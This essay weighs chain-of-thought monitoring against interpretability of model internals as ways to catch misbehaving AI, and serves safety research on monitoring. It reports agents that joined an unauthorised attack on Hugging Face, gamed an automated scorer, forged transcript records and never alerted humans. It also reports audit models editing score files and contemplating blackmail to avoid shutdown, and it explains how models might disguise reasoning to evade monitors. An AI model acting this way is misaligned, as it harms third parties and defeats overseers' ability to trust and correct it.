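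Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger one while being more readable, but it required more computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Monitors also improved when they did more reasoning, and in tests on OpenAI's o4-mini, this helped more when the monitor could see the trace. This matters because developers will probably have to use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger, untrusted ones. If a weak monitor can partly compensate by reasoning longer about a trace, the method can continue to work for a while as agents improve.

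The researchers also asked the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint in a meaningful way. The answers helped the monitor somewhat, but the new reasoning the agent wrote before answering helped more. Models revealed less in their answers to the user than in their traces, as one would expect if training shapes answers more strongly than traces. The result is preliminary because the team tried only a few kinds of question.

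These comparisons support reading traces in addition to actions, but give much less support for choosing traces over internals, because the main results don't include a monitor that uses activations. A funder couldn't tell from them whether the next ten researchers would achieve more with traces or with probes.

The score is also a poor guide to whether a monitor would be practical in daily use. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour and a developer monitors a million runs. The monitor from the example above would catch 80 of the 100 bad runs and raise almost 100,000 false alarms. Raising its specificity from 0.9 to 0.999 would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, yet its score would rise only from 0.72 to 0.80. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms are tolerable if the software can easily request another action from the model. They are much more of a burden if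 an engineer has to investigate each one.

OpenAI also acknowledges that each evaluation covers one aspect of reasoning, that models may recognise the tests, and that better-behaved models will give researchers fewer examples of misbehaviour to detect. Monitorability was also very low on the Scruples evaluation, which tests whether a monitor can detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

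### Can an unfaithful trace still be useful?

Many people doubt that reasoning traces are reliable because of a 2025 Anthropic experiment, in which two reasoning models mostly didn't mention the hints they had used. If a trace usually omits the true cause of an answer, a monitor that looks for harmful causes might miss most of those causes.

But using such a hint takes almost no reasoning. A model can adopt a suggested answer in a single pass through its layers, so the trace doesn't need to mention the hint. Korbak and colleagues criticise tests of this kind because they don't separate a model's need to write out its reasoning from its tendency to do so, and because they usually involve only simple questions.

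METR modified Anthropic's tests to make that distinction. According to PulseAugur's *AI chain-of-thought reasoning is informative for safety analysis despite unfaithfulness*, a brief machine-written summary, the traces were almost always faithful about the steps involved when using a clue required complex reasoning that the model had to write out. METR also built a detector that could identify with high accuracy when a model had used a clue, even if the trace was unfaithful. For instance, if the reasoning in a trace leads steadily towards answer B but the model then answers C without explanation, the sudden change is evidence of a clue, even though the trace never mentions one.

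The two results apply to different situations. Anthropic's experiment is a good reason not to trust a trace as a complete explanation. It applies most directly to influences that can affect an answer without much reasoning, such as a leaked answer, a prejudice or a wish to please the user. OpenAI's poor result on sycophancy fits this pattern. METR's result applies to tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, which matter most in the argument from working memory. There will be fewer of these tasks if models become able to do more reasoning internally.

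Both experiments used clues that researchers had planted in test questions, so neither shows what a model would write if it were trying to get past a monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared how well 12 models could control their traces with how hard they were to monitor, using instructions to add something to a trace, change its style or leave something out. The relationship varied with the instruction and the evaluation, so how well a model controls its traces is not yet a reliable guide to how hard it is to monitor, or vice versa.

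### Reading traces after a real incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in cybersecurity tests took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They describe the work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main evidence was some 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning.

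The traces were especially useful for working out motives. The investigators used AI models to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The models classified 97 as interested in how the test's automated scorer worked and 89 as interested in solutions to the task. An agent could have several motives, and the team did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Two agents with different motives might run the same commands, so a record of their actions would often not have revealed their motives.

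In the traces from samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators also found strong evidence that agents often recognised that their behaviour was unintended. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. These findings suggest what developers need to change in training. Clearer instructions might have been enough if the agents had misunderstood the ones they were given.

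The agents' attempts to falsify records support the trace view, because in this case their reasoning was in one respect a more reliable record than their actions. They wanted the scorer to believe that they had solved their tasks honestly, so they developed a way to make the transcript show commands or outputs that weren't real. At least 96 transcripts contained such forgeries, all of them small and obvious tests. Yet the agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, which would have exposed the deception to anyone who read it.

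This is what we would expect from the argument about training. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on traces, and suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading them, though the investigators aren't sure. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" If the agents wrote openly because they believed nobody would check their traces, models that know about monitoring may not write as openly.

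Greenblatt listed the agents' use of natural language among the factors that made the investigation easier but might not last. He still found it hard. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the team had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI analysts missed important details, made confident mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. But they thought they could not have done an investigation on this scale in the time they had without AI help.

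Noticing that one agent has started to do something forbidden is much easier than reconstructing how hundreds of agents cooperated over several days, so Fortune (2026) went too far in concluding from these problems that trace monitoring may not be a particularly effective defence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that its production safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI has also said that its current trace monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both claims are OpenAI's own judgements after the event, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation.

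A better objection is that detecting misbehaviour in one run is different from raising useful alarms across millions, as Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep. He is right, because even a low false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms at that scale. The incident is good evidence that readable reasoning helps people understand what went wrong, but only weak evidence that a monitor would have stopped it. More engineers could help by reducing false alarms, combining warnings from related runs and checking the monitors' results, so supporters of trace research can reasonably count the objection as a reason for more funding.

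### What a closing window implies

Supporters also argue that trace monitoring is fragile, which Pachocki acknowledged in September 2026. They conclude that trace research should come first, because some of it may not be possible later, while internals research still will be.

This is a sound argument for starting early, but it does not by itself justify a larger share of the budget. Suppose a better monitor takes six months to build and then yields 10 points of benefit for each year that leading models' reasoning stays readable. If it stays readable for two years, the project is worth 15 points if it starts now and 5 if it starts after a year. If it stays readable for only one year, the project is worth 5 points now and nothing after a year. The shorter window makes delay more dangerous, but it also cuts the value of starting now by two thirds.

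Some trace research will remain useful even after traces can no longer be monitored. Records of what misbehaving agents were trying to do could help researchers label examples for training probes. Evidence about monitorability can also influence design decisions before they become hard to reverse. Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results with each new model and to consider them when choosing an architecture. If the results get worse during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. Research that leads to such decisions could keep traces monitorable for longer, so it is most valuable when the loss of monitorability is near but can still be avoided.

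Korbak and colleagues also warn that monitoring may stop working in "more advanced, situationally aware models", meaning those that understand their own circumstances, including that they may be monitored. Such models might suppress unnecessary written reasoning and disguise whatever reasoning they still have to write. Monitoring could stop working well before superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Improvements to today's monitors would then help only with models built before monitoring stops working.

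How far to concentrate on traces therefore depends on how likely reasoning is to stay legible and how useful internals work would be in the latent future. In the invented example with 100 researchers, raising the chance that reasoning stays legible from 0.6 to 0.8 increased the best number to assign to traces from 55 to 76. A funder who also thinks internals work would be only half as useful in the latent future should assign 84 people to traces, but would still keep 16 on internals despite agreeing with the supporters of traces on both points.

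## The case for concentrating on model internals

Supporters of internals research would assign most of the 100 researchers to internals, where that funder assigned 16. Every neural network computes activations, even if it writes nothing, so a method for reading activations will always have something to read. Readable traces may last only a few more years. Internals research also matures slowly, so waiting for traces to fail would mean starting too late. Suppose a reliable tool takes six years to build and traces stop being useful in four. If work starts now, there will be two years without either, and a two-year delay would extend that gap to four.

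### A race with capabilities

The best-known version of this argument is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in April 2025. He compares judging a model by its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but isn't reliable. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that would very likely reveal flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, change its training and scan it again. In an early exercise, one team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

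Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He would bet strongly on a working MRI for AI models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's more ambitious goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

These dates are awkward for anyone planning for 2027 and 2028, because even if the bet is right, most of the benefit will come after those two years. If very powerful AI comes first, the tools will be half finished when people need them. Amodei replies that partial progress still helps, because each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. But the alternative he finds inadequate is external behaviour, and a readable trace is usually better evidence than behaviour alone. His argument for urgency is therefore stronger if traces are about to become less readable.

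The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which has more modest hopes for the field, thinks AI developers will probably shift to reasoning in vectors, and that this will break trace monitoring. It considers finding a replacement a high priority, although it can't yet tell which of today's experimental designs resemble future ones. The team also calls the internals of reasoning models extremely neglected. Most existing methods explain a single pass through the network, while a reasoning model's answer depends on many passes, with a random choice of token after each. This neglect makes an additional researcher's work on the problem more valuable.

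### Training a probe

To fit the probe in the date-function example, engineers write each label as a number y, 1 for cheating and 0 for honest. They start with all the weights *w* at zero, so that every example gets a score p of 0.5, and then repeat the adjustment

w ← w + η · Σ (y − p) · h

where η is a small step size and the sum runs over the examples. A cheating example that scores too low pulls the weights towards its vector, and an honest one that scores too high pushes them away. The offset *b* changes in the same way, without the *h*.

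A simpler method is to subtract the average vector for honest episodes from the average for cheating ones. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, averaging (1, 2) in honest episodes and (4, 3) in cheating ones. Then w = (3, 1). The average honest episode scores 3×1 + 1×2 = 5, and the average cheating one scores 15. A new episode with h = (3, 2) scores 11.

Engineers set the alarm threshold using episodes they kept out of training. If 10 out of 10,000 honest episodes score above 12, a threshold of 12 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The new episode, with a score of 11, would not raise an alarm, although it is closer to the cheating average. A threshold below 11 would flag it but also raise more false alarms.

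A probe takes little extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activations it reads. If a model performs 100 billion multiplications per token, a probe on a vector of 8,000 numbers increases that total by less than one ten-millionth. A developer can therefore run probes on all its traffic.

Monitors that read the internals of leading models have worked best on narrow targets. Google DeepMind credits Cunningham and colleagues with showing that such monitors detect misuse well, and Obeso and colleagues with producing the best hallucination probes so far by building a dedicated dataset. It calls Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work on deception a proof of concept, and warns that simple approaches to detecting deception have significant conceptual problems.

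Much of the difference is probably that misuse is easier to label than deception. A person can read a request and decide whether it asks for help with a weapon. To label a false statement as deceptive, a person has to know whether the model believed it, and the model may have been mistaken or playing a role. Probes' success with misuse is only weak evidence that they could replace trace monitors, because the evidence of misuse is often in the user's message, where any text monitor can read it.

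### Taking activations apart

A probe finds only the concepts its makers thought to label. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hoping to list the concepts a model represents, including those nobody had thought of. Anthropic's researchers found that most of the single neurons they examined in language models responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. Amodei attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping combinations of neurons.

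An SAE is a separate network that learns to undo the overlap. It converts an activation vector *h* into a long list *f* of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. In a standard version, training adjusts the weights to minimise

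‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises heavy use of features, with λ setting the balance.

For example, an SAE might have three features for activations with two numbers, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.7, 0.7). The SAE could rebuild the vector (2.1, 2.1) exactly from 2.1 of A and 2.1 of B, or from 3 of C. The strengths add up to 4.2 in the first case and 3 in the second, so training favours C. The SAE can therefore represent C as a concept of its own, even though there are more concepts than numbers in the vector.

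Researchers then work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it most, usually having another model do much of this. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. When its researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million features would cover at most 3% of them.

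In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and a decision to give them lower priority (Lewis Smith and colleagues, listed in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*). The main test was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes.

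A plausible reason is that the SAE rebuilds the vector only approximately and may discard information a monitor needs, while a probe can use the whole activation. The result is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect something researchers can already label. It is weaker evidence about their value for discovery, and Google DeepMind still includes them among the methods for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour.

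### The words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's July 2026 study introduced a method that needs neither labels nor an SAE. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they measured how a small change in the activations at token t affects the final layer at that token and at every later token t′. They averaged the results over token positions and a thousand prompts:

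J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Multiplying an activation vector by this matrix, and then by the matrix that converts the model's final layer into token scores, produces a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what the model is generally ready to output, not just what it is about to output in one context. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, because this kind of matrix is called a Jacobian.

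Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for the "ant" pattern, the answer changed to "6". Across 50 prompts with a hidden step, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of cases on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

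In a further experiment on 90 such prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a difference-of-averages probe for the hidden step and split its direction into two parts. The part that the lens could express usually carried 10 to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest changed it in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the first part. A probe can therefore respond mostly to information that the model contains but doesn't use for the task.

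The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest lens patterns at each token, across a band of layers. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression. Suppression hurt its performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. This is encouraging for the internals view because it suggests that the lens may be able to read steps that models stop writing down. So far, though, the evidence covers short chains of reasoning in ordinary transformers.

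### What the lens found in audits

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to scenarios from Anthropic's safety audits. In one, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the patterns related to being in a test, it attempted blackmail in 13.

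So part of the good behaviour depended on the model's suspicion that the scenario was a test, although it still declined in 93% of runs without that suspicion. A trace monitor would often have detected the suspicion too, because in 71% of the unmodified runs the model stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. With the lens, researchers could also remove the suspicion and see what changed, which they couldn't do by reading a trace.

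During an audit of Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The researchers also examined a model that others had deliberately trained in a way that made it cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of the model's responses, but almost none for a clean version. In a second model, trained to conceal a goal of exploiting biases in its reward system, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions.

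These results are impressive, but in the last two tests the researchers knew what was wrong with the model and could choose which words to count. An auditor who doesn't know will see long lists of words, some of them meaningless, and will have to decide which ones matter.

The study also used internals research to change behaviour. The team trained Haiku 4.5 on what it should write if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. Its average dishonesty score on a set of fabrication cases fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though nobody asked it to reflect during the tests. Removing the ethics-related lens patterns raised the score to 0.22. Advances like this could make internals work valuable even while traces remain readable, a benefit that the comparison with trace monitoring leaves out.

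Anthropic is optimistic in its plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that the lens can catch problems that might otherwise escape monitoring. The paper itself doesn't claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring or that every sophisticated plan must show up in it.

### The difficulty of proving a negative

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's work on language model interpretability, used to think interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025, after reading Amodei's essay, he explained why he had changed his mind. The old argument was that a deceptive model can produce whatever answers people want, but faking its own computations would be much harder. Nanda thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

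Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check their findings against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside the clean structures researchers prefer to study. The most serious problem is proving that something isn't there. If a search finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest or the tools may have missed it, and nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% of the network or 99.99% to tell which. A capable model might even learn to compute in ways the tools can't read.

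Nanda was not very confident in this forecast, partly because AI researchers might one day do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability work. But he thought no current approach would make safeguards against superintelligence highly reliable. For earlier, less advanced systems, he said interpretability was probably not his first choice and trace monitoring looked like an easier gain. His view carries some weight because he has a professional interest in the opposite conclusion, but it doesn't settle the question for models that stop reasoning in text.

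He still had doubts after the July 2026 study. Anthropic invited his assessment, which appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and found the evidence for an internal working memory compelling. But on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the hidden step, so a simpler explanation may hold there. He expects the lens to be "useful (but limited)", mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and to produce many false positives. He writes that almost no existing interpretability technique can reliably flag everything important.

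One reply is that internals research can have a more modest goal. The team at Google DeepMind changed direction in 2025 and no longer aims for a near-complete understanding of a model. It prefers to test its methods on practical tasks and to collect evidence about single suspicious incidents, such as whether a model that weakened some security code was scheming or confused. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could study the agents' motives by reading their traces. If the agents had used latent reasoning, the investigators would have needed internals tools to do this.

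The other reply is that an unreliable tool is still useful if it fails in different cases from existing tools. A probe that catches half of what a trace monitor misses cuts the misses by half, even if it would be a poor monitor on its own. Both replies are good reasons to fund internals work, but they don't show that most researchers should do it, because making them means giving up the claim that only internals can provide real assurance.

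### When would internals tools be ready to replace trace monitoring?

Internals monitors would be ready when a developer could stop monitoring the trace and still catch nearly as much misbehaviour. Researchers could test this by giving one monitor the trace and another the activations, showing both the agent's actions, and comparing how much misbehaviour each catches at the same false-alarm rate. The test should include kinds of misbehaviour missing from the internals monitor's training examples, because a trace monitor can look for a new kind given only a short description. The internals monitor would also have to work soon after each new model appears and keep working when a model has reason to evade it.

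The lens is much faster to prepare than SAEs. Its matrices need computing only once per model, and Nanda found that ten short prompts seemed to be enough. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, and a person or model has to interpret each feature.

Unfamiliar misbehaviour is harder to detect. The lens needs no labels, but it can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It may also miss behaviour that has become automatic. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as it read a Spanish passage, the model called the language French but kept writing in fluent Spanish. They warn that misaligned behaviour could become as automatic and bypass the patterns that the lens reads. This weakens the argument that internals work can cover harmful acts too simple to need a written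 plan. A probe on the full activations might still catch such acts if researchers had suitable examples.

A few striking audits show that the lens can reveal hidden reasoning, but even a perfect record in so few tests couldn't establish how often it fails to. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of harmful cases, researchers would have to see it catch about 300 in a row. For 0.1%, they would need about 3,000. The cases would also have to differ from one another and resemble the misbehaviour of future models.

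On this evidence, internals tools are ready to help auditors and screen for some narrow problems, but they are years from replacing trace monitoring. Amodei's range of 2030 to 2035 looks more realistic than Anthropic's goal for 2027. Even a funder who gives the legible future a probability of only 0.3 should therefore be careful about concentrating on internals. In the invented example, the best number of researchers on internals falls from 79 to 54 if their work turns out to be half as useful in the latent future as assumed.

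## The case for combining the two

The invented example with 100 researchers added the value of trace research to the value of internals research. Supporters of combining the two go further and claim that each kind of work makes the other more productive. If they are right, even a funder with a strong preference for one side should divide its researchers more evenly.

### Complements and substitutes

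Two research programmes are complements if progress in one makes further work on the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes that work less valuable. For example, a new road is more valuable when there are more lorries to use it, and less valuable when a railway runs beside it.

The invented example can include this effect with one more term. If T people work on traces and M on internals,

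expected value = a√T + b√M + c√(TM)

where a and b depend, as before, on the chance that reasoning stays legible. A positive c makes the programmes complements and a negative c makes them substitutes. With c at 0.1, an even split of 100 people earns 5 extra points, and with c at −0.1 it loses 5. The table shows the best split between traces and internals.

| Chance of legible future | Substitutes (c = −0.1) | No interaction | Complements (c = 0.1) |
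|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 69 / 31 | 55 / 45 | 53 / 47 |
| 0.9 | 99 / 1 | 84 / 16 | 72 / 28 |

A funder who is 90% sure that future AI systems will have legible reasoning traces thinks trace research is a much better investment on its own than research on internals. If the two are complements, this funder should still put 28 people on internals instead of 16. If they are substitutes, it should put almost nobody there. A funder who is 60% sure already has a fairly even split, so its decision hardly changes if the two are complements.

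Supporters point to four ways in which the methods could help each other, and the sign of c may differ between them.

### Traces as a source of labels

Labels for probes are easy to get from written reasoning because a person or a language model can read it. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) used school mathematics problems with worked solutions and added incorrect steps as negative examples. It trained probes on the activations of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Probes on the best heads classified steps as correct or incorrect with up to 85% accuracy.

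Examples of misbehaviour are harder to collect than examples of arithmetic mistakes. *AgentDecept* (2026) turned judgments of agents' transcripts into labels for three probes, which looked for falsification, concealment and equivocation. Labelling took little effort, but the transcripts contained too few real cases of concealment and equivocation, so the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash write artificial dialogues from 12 scenario templates.

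In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider labels taken from reasoning traces sound for current models but doubt that they will be enough in future. Suppose such labels are used to train a probe on a model's activations. If 100 of 1,000 episodes are deceptive and the trace reveals the deception in 80 of them, the other 20 are labelled honest, so training pushes the probe to ignore the cases that the trace monitor misses. The probe may still catch them if deception looks similar in the activations whether or not the trace reveals it, but otherwise it will miss them too.

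Researchers can avoid this problem by using labels that don't depend on the trace. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation itself shows whether the model's last statement is false. In many of them, a user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" after a plainly honest or plainly deceptive answer. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, yet probes trained on this data detected several kinds of lie that a reader couldn't identify from the conversation. The team still found traces useful in the evaluation, where they used a trace monitor to check which denials of a hidden goal were really lies.

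### Checking whether a written step mattered

A trace monitor may flag a passage that had no effect on what the model did. Internals methods could help identify these cases. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) introduced VERITAS, a system that tracks how information relevant to the reasoning arises and moves through the layers as the model writes. At detecting unfaithful reasoning, a classifier trained on the resulting features outperformed a language model judge by 28.4% and ordinary probing by 16.0%.

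That classifier predicts whether reasoning is faithful, but to prove that a particular step changed the answer, researchers have to intervene, and interventions on activations can fail badly. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe detected faulty reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe reached 0.79 at the first step, before any error appeared in the text. But when the researchers copied activations from correct reasoning into incorrect reasoning, the output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero. Three other interventions also failed, so the researchers could not use the signal to correct the errors it detected.

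Experiments on the reasoning text are often simpler than experiments on model internals. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang (2026) cut traces short at different points, forced the model to answer, and measured how much reward it could expect. A model that has found a shortcut can get the reward after little of its reasoning. This test improved on the strongest trace monitor by over 65% in mathematics and on a smaller one by over 30% in coding, without reading any activations.

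Internals methods and experiments on the text are alternative ways to test whether the reasoning mattered. Internals methods may be more useful for explaining why it mattered. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes rerunning a model about 100 times from just before and just after a sentence to see whether the sentence changes the chance of a correct answer. This text experiment complements internals methods because it picks out a few important steps, which researchers can then study with internals tools.

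### Reading activations while the model writes

A probe can also give a warning before the trace is complete. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early they could predict a model's multiple-choice answer. They trained probes on activations from the first part of a trace, then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same part and asked whether the model had settled on an answer. As a further check, they made the model answer early.

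For DeepSeek-R1, the result depended heavily on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions mainly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the trace monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose together. The average difference in how fast the two accuracies rose over the trace was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227.

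Part of the gap comes from the design. The monitor had to wait for signs that the model had reached an answer, while the probe was trained to predict the answer as early as possible. Still, the pattern fits the argument from working memory, because a model that can answer from recall doesn't need its trace. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found failures of trace monitoring at three levels of necessity in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, so a hard task doesn't guarantee a useful trace. This complicates the division that the pattern might suggest, with probes used for easy tasks and traces for hard ones.

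In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied a case closer to misbehaviour. They gave three small open models questions with a hint and kept only the traces that never mentioned it. A probe on the activations before the first word of the trace detected the hint's influence about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model, did from the whole trace. A probe at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano. Leaving out the traces that mention the hint puts the trace monitor at a disadvantage, so the study can't show which method is better overall. It is more informative about combining them, since the probe would then be needed mainly for cases the trace doesn't reveal.

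These comparisons often set a probe with special training against a text monitor with none. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested ways to detect that an agent was about to leak a secret. Two untrained text monitors that read the agent's reasoning scored only 0.60 and 0.36, far below the probe. The researchers also trained a simple text classifier on the same examples, to separate the benefit of training from the benefit of activations. Training alone doesn't always explain the difference. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) compared a probe with text classifiers also trained to predict unsafe answers from traces. The probe's F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms, was about 70, while the classifiers reached only about 50.

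### An invented combined monitor

As an illustration, suppose a trace monitor misses 20% of harmful runs and a probe misses 30%. If the developer blocks every run that either one flags, a harmful run gets through only when both miss it. If the misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of harmful runs.

In practice, a run that is hard for one monitor may be hard for the other too. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

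share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

With ρ at 0.5, this is 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15%. Given these miss rates, ρ can be at most about 0.76, at which point the probe catches nothing that the trace monitor misses.

| Correlation between misses | Missed if either alarm is enough | Missed if both must raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 35% |
| 0.76 | 20% | 30% |

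Using both monitors also increases false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, and these errors are independent, the pair flags almost 2%. In a million honest runs, that is 19,900 false alarms instead of 10,000. The developer could instead make the trace monitor more sensitive until it produced as many false alarms as the pair. If that cut its misses from 20% to 15%, adding a probe with a correlation of 0.5 would offer no advantage.

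Even with independent errors, the two detectors are usually substitutes. Suppose researchers improve the probe so that it misses 20% of cases instead of 30%. If the trace monitor misses 20%, the improvement lowers combined misses from 6% to 4%, a reduction of 2 percentage points. If better trace research has already cut the monitor's misses to 10%, the reduction is only 1 point. But if traces become less readable and the monitor misses 60%, the reduction is 6 points. Work on probes is therefore a kind of insurance, most useful when trace monitoring fails.

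A fixed safety standard can change this. If a developer could release a model only when its monitors missed fewer than 5% of harmful runs, the original pair would fall just short. A small improvement in either monitor would be very valuable, but only because the other was already good enough to bring the pair close to the standard.

### A combination tested in practice

The best measurement of a combined system comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which combined a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with a text classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both screened for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the model's safeguards.

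The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so the combination couldn't block more attacks just by refusing more often. A weighted average of the two scores let through substantially fewer attacks than either the probe or the classifier alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers that required more compute. The probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were with each other, which helps explain the result. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which may slightly overstate the combination's performance, although equal weights were nearly as good.

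In the production version, the probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the text classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, with blocking turned off, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%. People testing its defences made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability.

This is strong evidence that a probe and a text monitor can make mistakes that are different enough to make combining them useful. However, it concerns misuse by users, and a reasoning model trying to avoid detection might mislead both monitors in the same cases.

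### When the two disagree

Disagreement between the monitors can help a developer decide which runs people should review. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are harmful, the monitors have the invented miss and false-alarm rates used earlier, and their errors are independent. Both monitors flag 56 harmful runs and about one honest run, so the developer can block these automatically. Exactly one monitor flags another 38 harmful runs and 196 honest ones. An engineer who reviews those 234 runs will find a real problem in about one in six.

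Real disagreements are harder to interpret. *A False Average* (2026) used language models to monitor coding agents that had cheated and whose reasoning had been reworded to sound innocent. It also trained a probe on the monitor's activations. With a smaller monitor, the probe separated cheating from honest work with an AUROC of 0.94, while the monitor's stated verdict reached only 0.57. With a larger one, the figures were 0.98 and 0.69. The experiment couldn't establish why the probe did better, so it doesn't show that the monitor detected the cheating and failed to report it. When the smaller monitor was given only the actions, the probe's score fell to 0.78, little better than an ordinary monitor of actions. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to investigate but doesn't show which monitor is right.

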